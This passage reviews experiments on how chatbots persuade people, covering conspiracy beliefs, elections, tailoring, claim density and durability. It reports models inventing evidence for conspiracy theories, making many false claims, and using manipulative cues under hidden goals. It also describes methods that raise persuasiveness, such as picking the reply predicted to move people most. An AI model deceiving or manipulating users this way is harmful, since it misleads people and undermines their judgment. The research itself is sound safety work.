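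Other checks suggested that the same vector changed more than warmth. The rate of sycophantic answers on a standard test rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Even when the chatbot had no memory of earlier chats, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 13 points higher for seeming personalized. If a relationship-seeking chatbot is more persuasive, the reason could be its warmth, its readiness to agree, or the impression that it remembers the user.

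Hackenburg and Wagner's team forced the AI to write short, slow messages to reduce the information it gave, but this apparently made it less warm too. People's ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by 7. Length was also hard to control because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target daily. If the goal was an average of 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, it needed to average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words over the rest.

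### Threats to validity and their remedies

Participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. They can usually tell when a chat is meant to persuade them. In Velez and colleagues' study, people rated the openly persuasive chat 1.55 standard deviations higher than a placebo chat for "trying to persuade" them. An active control, such as a chat about recipes, doesn't solve this, because the participants in it don't know which answer the researchers want.

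One remedy is to ask participants again much later. Hackenburg and Wagner's team did so after five to ten months and still found an effect, which they argue is hard to reconcile with people merely saying what researchers wanted to hear. That argument holds for the part of the effect that lasted, but that part was only 1.9 points of an original 12.9. The other 11 points might be real persuasion that faded or politeness that was never persuasion, and the follow-up doesn't show which. Measuring actions helps more, because people are less likely to sign a petition under their own name just to be polite.

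Uneven dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. If people who dislike the AI's arguments quit before the final rating, the AI will look more persuasive than it is. Between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees dropped out in the studies of expert persuaders, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between conditions. The researchers used Lee bounds to estimate how much this could have changed the results. If 96 of 100 people finish with the AI and 92 of 100 with a human, the analyst removes the four AI finishers who moved furthest towards its position and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and removes the four who moved least. The two results are the lowest and highest effects possible given the extra finishers, provided that nobody who quit with the AI would have finished with a human. The AI was still more persuasive than humans at the lower bound. The "levers"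 team used a simpler method and assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

Paid attention is a harder problem because the experiments depend on payment. Researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a system designed to persuade them, so they learn what effect such a conversation has but not how often one would otherwise happen. Velez and colleagues measured both by having an everyday chatbot argue against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject arose naturally over eight weeks. The average shift was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one assigned conversation.

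Many of those users never saw an argument. Being in the persuasion group raised the share who saw at least one by 51 percentage points. Assuming that the assignment had no effect on anyone else, the effect on people who saw an argument was about 0.07 (0.034 divided by 0.51). That is still far below 0.36, perhaps because the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the assigned conversation. Even in this study, people were paid to hold ten conversations a week.

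Most participants come from online panels, and they may not resemble the public. The "levers" team reweighted their sample to match the British census on age, sex and education and got much the same results. Weighting can't correct for traits that a census doesn't record, such as willingness to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. Nai and Vargiu suggested that existing habits of using AI might drive part of the effect in the US election experiment. Random assignment should have balanced those habits across the groups, so they probably didn't create the effect, but the effect could well be larger or smaller among people without them. Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues ran their tests in Britain, the United States and India, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

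### Tests without human persuadees

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics rules prevent researchers from causing serious harm. Developers and academics therefore also use tests that don't try to persuade real people.

In one kind of test, a second language model plays the person being persuaded. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), for example, had one model argue with another that played a sceptic, and scored the argument by how much the probabilities the sceptic assigned to possible beliefs changed. The measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more. By itself it ignores direction, so a sceptic who became more hostile would also raise the score.

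The larger doubt is whether simulated people resemble real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) also cites evidence that simulated users are too cooperative, but it cites another study in which outcomes rose or fell at similar rates for participants and their simulated "twins". Better design may make simulators more realistic. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary models told to act as persuadees scored 64 for human-likeness, against a human reference of 80. A simulator that kept an explicit, updated record of its character's beliefs scored 81. But a good score for changing beliefs in a human-like way over a few turns is little evidence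 that a simulator can reproduce how people grow attached to someone over a month.

Researchers also use models to read conversations and label what they contain. Akbulut and colleagues had a model look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They tested the model on 499 replies that people had labelled, all about public policy, so they used it only on policy conversations. In the "levers" experiments, a model's counts of factual claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, though a model could achieve that correlation and still count too many claims every time. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds.

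Benchmarks combine a fixed set of prompts or scenarios with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models easily. Akbulut and colleagues list several, including MACHIAVELLI, which tests for deception and power-seeking, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. DarkBench comes closest to measuring companion-like behaviour, since it covers sycophancy and tactics for keeping users in the conversation. Kirk's team built something similar when they scored 100 models for relationship-seeking, but each model answered each prompt only once. A single reply can show that a model is inclined to say it missed someone, but not whether the user comes back because of it.

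Some developers also test their own models on people. Akbulut's team at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative cues. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told only not to deceive. Comparing the two separates what the model can do when told to manipulate from what it does without being told. On policy topics, 30% of its replies contained a manipulative cue in the first condition and 9% in the second. Both figures rose when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, so using simulated participants can distort the model's behaviour as well as the participants'.

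The participants could give up part of a small bonus to act on their decision, so the study tested more than their opinions. But they used the model only once, and the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. The list of eight cues also leaves out flattery and claims of affection, so a chatbot could tell Daniel how much it had missed him, then recommend the fixed tariff, and not be marked for any of the cues.

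## Experiments on political and factual beliefs

Early experiments suggested that language models can change people's minds with facts. Theories of politically motivated reasoning predict that this should rarely happen, because people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell and was still lower two months later, while belief barely changed among people who chatted with the model about something else. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to theories that are still taking shape.

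### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether a model that can argue people out of a false theory can also argue them into one. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, and comparing them would have mixed those differences up with the effect of the conversation.

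In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, average belief started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference between the size of the two effects could easily be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had about the same effect in the second experiment, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. This model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after the model supplied some invented evidence.

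Arguing against a theory did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. Arguing against a theory also had more effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, the share who would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after a conversation against it. After a conversation meant to argue in favour, the share rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models and fell by 21 with the fourth, GPT-5.2, which usually didn't follow the instruction. False beliefs were also easy to reverse. When the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had the model correct its false claims, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. But that correction came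 within minutes, and people misled outside an experiment would rarely get one.

These experiments also offer some evidence on whether an agreeable chatbot persuades more. In the first two, participants found the chatbot that promoted the theory more collaborative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting chatbot affirmed something people already half suspected, whereas the other had to contradict them. But the promoting chatbot did not change people's beliefs more, as it should have if agreeableness contributed much to persuasion. This isn't a clean test, because the two chatbots also had different facts to use. The ratings weren't stable either, since across all four experiments people rated the chatbot that argued against the theory slightly better overall.

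### Candidates and ballot measures

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the US election experiment that Nai and Vargiu refereed, similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In the American election experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

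Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gaps were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps are not comparable with effects measured against a control group, because the two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions and each moved them only about half that far. In Canada, for example, one chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and the other moved them 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre.

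In the American experiment, the effect was larger among people who opposed the candidate the chatbot argued for. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the overall American shift was "not a huge effect", though bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

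Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about Harris and Trump. The Massachusetts results fit that guess, since few voters there probably had a settled view on psychedelics. Among people without an extreme position, those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some of the models to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. The gap between the two groups shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot that argued for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. The instruction eliminated most of the gap in both countries, as we would expect if chatbots persuade by supplying arguments. But it removed facts and reasoning together, so the experiment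 can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how persuasive an especially warm chatbot could have been without either.

### Model size, training and instructions

The election experiments used a few models. In the "levers" experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models on 707 British political issues to find out what makes one more persuasive than another. Their total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each study they joined, and 42,357 different people took part.

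Bigger models were more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computation used in pretraining, and each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points to the treatment effect. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, so that only size varied, the increase was 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which companies post-train with their own methods, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that making a leading model a hundred times bigger would add only 3.2 points.

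Developers can also use post-training specifically to make a model more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' 7.3 and made a small version of Llama about as persuasive as the August GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the year before. The same technique added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

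Fine-tuning on successful dialogues did not make the models in the experiments above more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments did help. In that study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, and the fine-tuned model changed attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more than the same model had before that step. But the earlier version was a small model trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have had a lot of room for improvement. A further round of training on pairs of better and worse arguments did not make it more persuasive.

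The model's instructions affected its persuasiveness about as much as its training did. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, and every other strategy's effect was more than half a point smaller than that. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

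Two of the strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simplest prompt. Moral reframing links a policy to the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before arguing. Of the eight strategies, deep canvassing comes closest to building rapport, so its poor result is evidence against the idea that rapport persuades. The evidence is weak because, as the researchers point out, people may find a chatbot's listening less convincing than a person's. Listening also uses up turns, and the average conversation had only seven.

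The advantage these researchers found for conversation over a written message is not universal either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which interactive messages meant to make people think harder were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies were smaller, so they could easily have missed a difference of three points.

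### More claims and less accuracy

The prompts, models and training methods that persuaded best also raised claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims that the persuader makes in a conversation. The reply that gave Daniel the price of the fixed tariff, the point at which it would save him money and the regulator's forecast contained three such claims, while the flattering reply contained none.

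When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to supply information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

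Many of the claims were wrong. Another language model checked 466,769 of them and rated 81% as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy fell where persuasion rose. For the March GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. Other changes had these effects:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (pp) |
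|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of solid ones. The first two rows could mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths, but the last row shows that a model told to make things up became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also persuaded no better once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The evidence is thin, though, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

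The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training at 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai take this to mean that persuasive AI can exploit gaps in models' knowledge, even when instructed to be truthful. But the fact-checker was again a language model, and some of its scores reflected more than accuracy. In one example that Lin and colleagues published, it gave a paragraph praising Harris's openness 0 out of 100 on the grounds that it was subjective and biased.

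Instructing a model to be truthful can make it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The effect shrank partly because the model did not really argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, where the model often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

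When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, even though only about 6% of its claims in that condition were now clearly false. It misled people by choosing suggestive but true facts and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss. Rand makes the same point about political persuasion in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), saying that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

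The fourth experiment compared four newer models, this time with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. Of the claims they made, 41%, 82% and 89% respectively were false, so the more persuasive models made a smaller share of false claims, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a chatbot will promote a falsehood on request therefore depends on its developer's choices.

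Users probably can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and were associated with about as much persuasion. A false statistic looks much like a true one, and people can hardly look things up in the middle of a chat.

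### AI against practised human persuaders

If claim density drives persuasion, AI should be more persuasive than even very skilled people, because it can produce facts faster than anyone can type them. The study of expert persuaders tested this with the information prompt that had worked best in the "levers" experiments. The table gives the results for ten British policy issues.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
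|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people and eliminated the less persuasive over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. As a group, the debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, and they averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with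 the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

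Limiting the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed worked much better. The AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that making more claims helps AI persuade. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two studies, the number of claims predicted persuasion with an R² of 0.89, meaning that a fitted line accounts for 89% of the variation. In a model that included both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. The researchers leave open why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person,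 or people might treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 13 points, each the average of a whole condition. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes nearly all the differences between individuals, so a line can fit the averages closely even if claims explain little about why one person changed their mind and another did not. Anything else that rises with claims across conditions, such as message length or speed, would also fit well. The reported R² among the human persuaders alone is also 0.89, but the first two studies had only four groups of them. Four unrelated points would fall that close to a line about 6% of the time.

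The slowed AI is better evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random. But slowing it changed the length of its messages, the wait between them and the number of claims at once. It also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less. The researchers reply that ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by almost twice as much, so the restriction acted mainly on information. That reading is reasonable, but the size of a change in a rating doesn't show how much the change matters for persuasion. The seven-point drop in feeling understood could have had no effect on persuasion, or it could account for a good part of the 4.2 points.

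The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters also fits the claims explanation a little awkwardly. Judging by the coaching figures, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, yet they matched an AI that made 12. The researchers plot claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each halving of the number reduces persuasion by the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 is 1.6 halvings and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 2.6 per halving. Going from 12 to 4.6 is another 1.4 halvings, so the slowed AI should have led by about 3.6 points, but the interval rules out a lead above 1.6.

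This conclusion does not necessarily hold if every claim adds the same amount, since the expected lead is then only 1.2 points, which is consistent with the data. Otherwise, either the humans got more out of each claim, or the AI lost some of its 4.2 points for reasons other than claims. The study's regression provides weak evidence for the same thing. At the same number of claims, and with the slowed AI included, it estimates that humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0.

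Rapport could account for part of that difference, and so could better-chosen arguments. Some evidence counts against rapport. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies and may have saved the stories for people who seemed unmoved by facts, which could hide a benefit of rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment on persuasion by video in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make people more persuasive.

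None of the experiments in this section varied only the AI's warmth while keeping its claims the same, or removed only the claims while keeping the warmth. Claim density is the best-supported explanation for the AI's persuasive advantage, but these experiments can't rule out a modest contribution from feeling understood.

### How long the change lasts

In the "levers" experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the shift in Americans' candidate preference lasted over a month. They based this on how well each person's shift straight after the conversation predicted the shift remaining at the follow-up, and found that 0.34 points remained for every point of immediate shift. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because each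 person's immediate shift includes changes that the chatbot didn't cause.

When the researchers did compare the groups directly, about a quarter of the original 2.9-point effect remained, or 0.7 points, and they could not distinguish it from zero. Fewer than 2,000 people came back, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size and is weak evidence either way.

The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. It reached 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which may be no effect at all, so the AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up (published their plan in advance), so its results deserve a little less confidence than the original ones.

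Most of the change seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part fades much more slowly. If people kept only 40% of the remaining change each month, as they did in the first month of the "levers" experiments, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

The AI's effect showed no sign of fading faster than the humans' effect. The AI kept 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for the humans, though the difference is very uncertain because so little of either effect was left. This is a problem for one version of the claims explanation, in which people agreed with the AI only because its list of facts looked impressive. Under the elaboration likelihood model, such a change should fade faster than one based on careful thought. Hackenburg and colleagues had considered that likely,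 since long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

The change was small, at two points, most of a year after a 14-minute conversation that people were paid to have. The researchers conclude that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI, but their study doesn't show whether further conversations would sustain the change or add to it.

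## Experiments on addressing the user as an individual

A chatbot trying to change someone's mind about energy tariffs might choose more persuasive facts if it knows that person's age, job and politics. Hackenburg and colleagues describe widespread concern that AI will "microtarget" people in this way, and several experiments have tested whether doing so makes it more persuasive.

### What counts as tailoring

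A chatbot can use Daniel's name, mention his background ("as a nurse, you'll know what a cold flat does to people"), or match his personality, for example by stressing security to someone who worries a lot. It can also respond to the reason he has just given. If he says he might move in the spring, it can tell him what leaving the contract early would cost.

Yazan and colleagues use an older classification that separates some of these methods. Using the reader's name or mentioning their background signals that the message is meant for them and makes it feel relevant. Content matching changes the argument itself to fit what drives the reader's decision.

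Any chatbot that reads its user's messages can tailor its replies to what they say. In most experiments, the "untailored" chatbot still does this but has no profile of the person. Comparing it with a tailored chatbot therefore shows what the profile adds to a conversation that is already fairly personal.

### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. The software assigned the sides at random, and each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants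 rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human with no personal information (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one in three people who debate a human end up at 4 or 5 on the scale, the odds are 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 0.5. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.906, which corresponds to a probability of 48%. In this example, the share of people who agree rises by about 14 percentage points, which is a large effect but much smaller than "81% more persuasive" suggests.

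Salvi and colleagues also report that, ignoring ties, the tailored GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two kinds of opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812), where 50% would mean no difference. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

Much of that advantage came from people agreeing less with human opponents after the debate. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reported that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while those who debated the tailored GPT-4 moved an average of 0.14 points towards it. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they had to argue their own side before reading their opponent's.

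The bigger problem is that the 81.2% compares an AI that had personal information with humans who had none, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating GPT-4. Without the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% relative to humans, which could easily be chance. Compared with the untailored version, the tailored GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that they had made a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that tailoring gives GPT-4 an advantage.

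Dalmiere and colleagues wrongly cite the 81.2% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and say there is a consensus that tailoring is decisive. They tailored the texts from all their models in the same way, so their experiment can't show whether tailoring helped.

### Tailored AI against untailored AI

In the "levers" experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared untailored chatbots with chatbots tailored by three methods. The first added the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same information to pick the reply with the highest predicted effect. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an untailored effect of 8.5 points, and no method in any of the studies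 added more than 1 point. This is good evidence that tailoring increased the persuasive effect, but only by about a twentieth.

Lin and colleagues used a stricter comparison in their fourth experiment, on the Polish election. The untailored chatbots had instructions not to adapt to the person's concerns, arguments, questions, views or background. They could briefly acknowledge each message, but then had to return to generic reasons for supporting their candidate. Without tailoring, the 9.9-point gap between people whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates was an estimated 1.6 points smaller, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. Tailoring may therefore have contributed anything from nothing to more than half of the effect.

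The restricted chatbots also did less empathetic listening and rapport-building, based on labels from language models. The experiment is therefore also a weak test of whether these behaviours persuade people, and it found no clear sign that they do.

Tailoring probably does not explain one result from Poland that seems to favour it. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the tailored chatbot that argued for him raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the one that argued for his opponent. This effect disappeared in the untailored version, but it also disappeared in a version that kept the personal details and dropped the advice on how to argue.

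Yazan and colleagues point out that tailoring looked like the most effective strategy in a later analysis of the first three experiments by Lin's team. All the chatbots in those experiments tailored their answers, so the analysis could only compare conversations with more tailoring to those with less. People who explain themselves at length give a chatbot more information to use in tailoring its answers, and they may also be more willing to reconsider. When the researchers assigned tailoring at random, they couldn't detect an advantage.

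Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom, were about as persuasive as generic ones. They had a model summarise the main argument of each message, and the arguments were much the same in the tailored and generic versions. GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the argument, which may be why tailoring made so little difference.

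### Why the results might differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Salvi's team found that tailored AI had a large advantage over humans, while the other studies found that it had little or no advantage over untailored AI. Comparing tailored with untailored AI in Salvi's data gives an interval wide enough to include a gain as small as the one in the "levers" experiments.

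Another possibility is that the personal data were too poor to be useful. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested part of this idea in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues, using between one and nine facts about the reader. Using more facts didn't make the messages detectably more persuasive. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for untailored messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person moved it by 3.1 points, clearly less than untailored ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, wrongly tailored messages also consistently did worst, and correctly tailored ones beat generic ones in only one of the two studies.

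Tailoring can backfire when the system guesses wrong about the user. It may also backfire when the system's facts about the user are right, because knowing that someone is a 60-year-old Republican doesn't reveal what they think about sanctions on China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may reduce a group to its most common opinion and produce messages that readers find stereotyped.

Demographic facts may also be the wrong kind of data. According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring to a trait shouldn't work if the person doesn't care about that trait, and that personality or moral values would be better. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report four studies with 1,788 participants in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles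 were more influential than unmatched messages. But *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* describes these results as evidence of how persuasive people found the messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness as a separate outcome from attitude change, since people's opinion of a persuader often doesn't match what they go on to think or do.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their result doesn't rule out better forms of tailoring. The "levers" experiments used richer data, including people's reasons in their own words, but tailoring still added very little. None of these conversational experiments used a personality profile or the kind of detail a chatbot could accumulate over months of chats.

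Strength of opinion has weaker support as an explanation. Salvi's team sorted their topics by how strongly a separate group of people felt about them. On the topics with the strongest opinions, the tailored GPT-4's advantage over humans was no longer statistically significant, and Yazan and colleagues take this to mean that tailoring doesn't work on strong opinions. But the estimate was still +64.2%, and the overall figure of 81.2% falls well within its interval (−14.7% to +216.1%). Each group of topics had only a third of the debates, so the study was unlikely to detect a difference between groups. If tailoring works when opinions are weak, it should also have helped in Yazan's own experiment, where nobody had a prior opinion about the fictional project, but tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive.

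Tailoring may also matter less when a chatbot has room for many arguments. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, so it could make only a few points and had to choose them well. The tailored version's style was much the same, so they suspect it did better because it raised different issues. A chatbot that makes 25 claims will probably mention the one that matters to Daniel anyway. This would explain the pattern, but none of these studies varied both tailoring and the number of arguments. The explanation also fits poorly with the null results for single messages, which were short enough for the choice of argument to matter.

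Other evidence suggests that more information doesn't always help. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the information prompt from the "levers" experiments and found no overall advantage over simply telling the model to persuade. With GPT-4.1, the prompt reduced the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Perhaps a simple instruction already produces as many arguments as people can use, but the result also weakens the case that claim density explains persuasion in general.

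### Conversation compared with a fixed message

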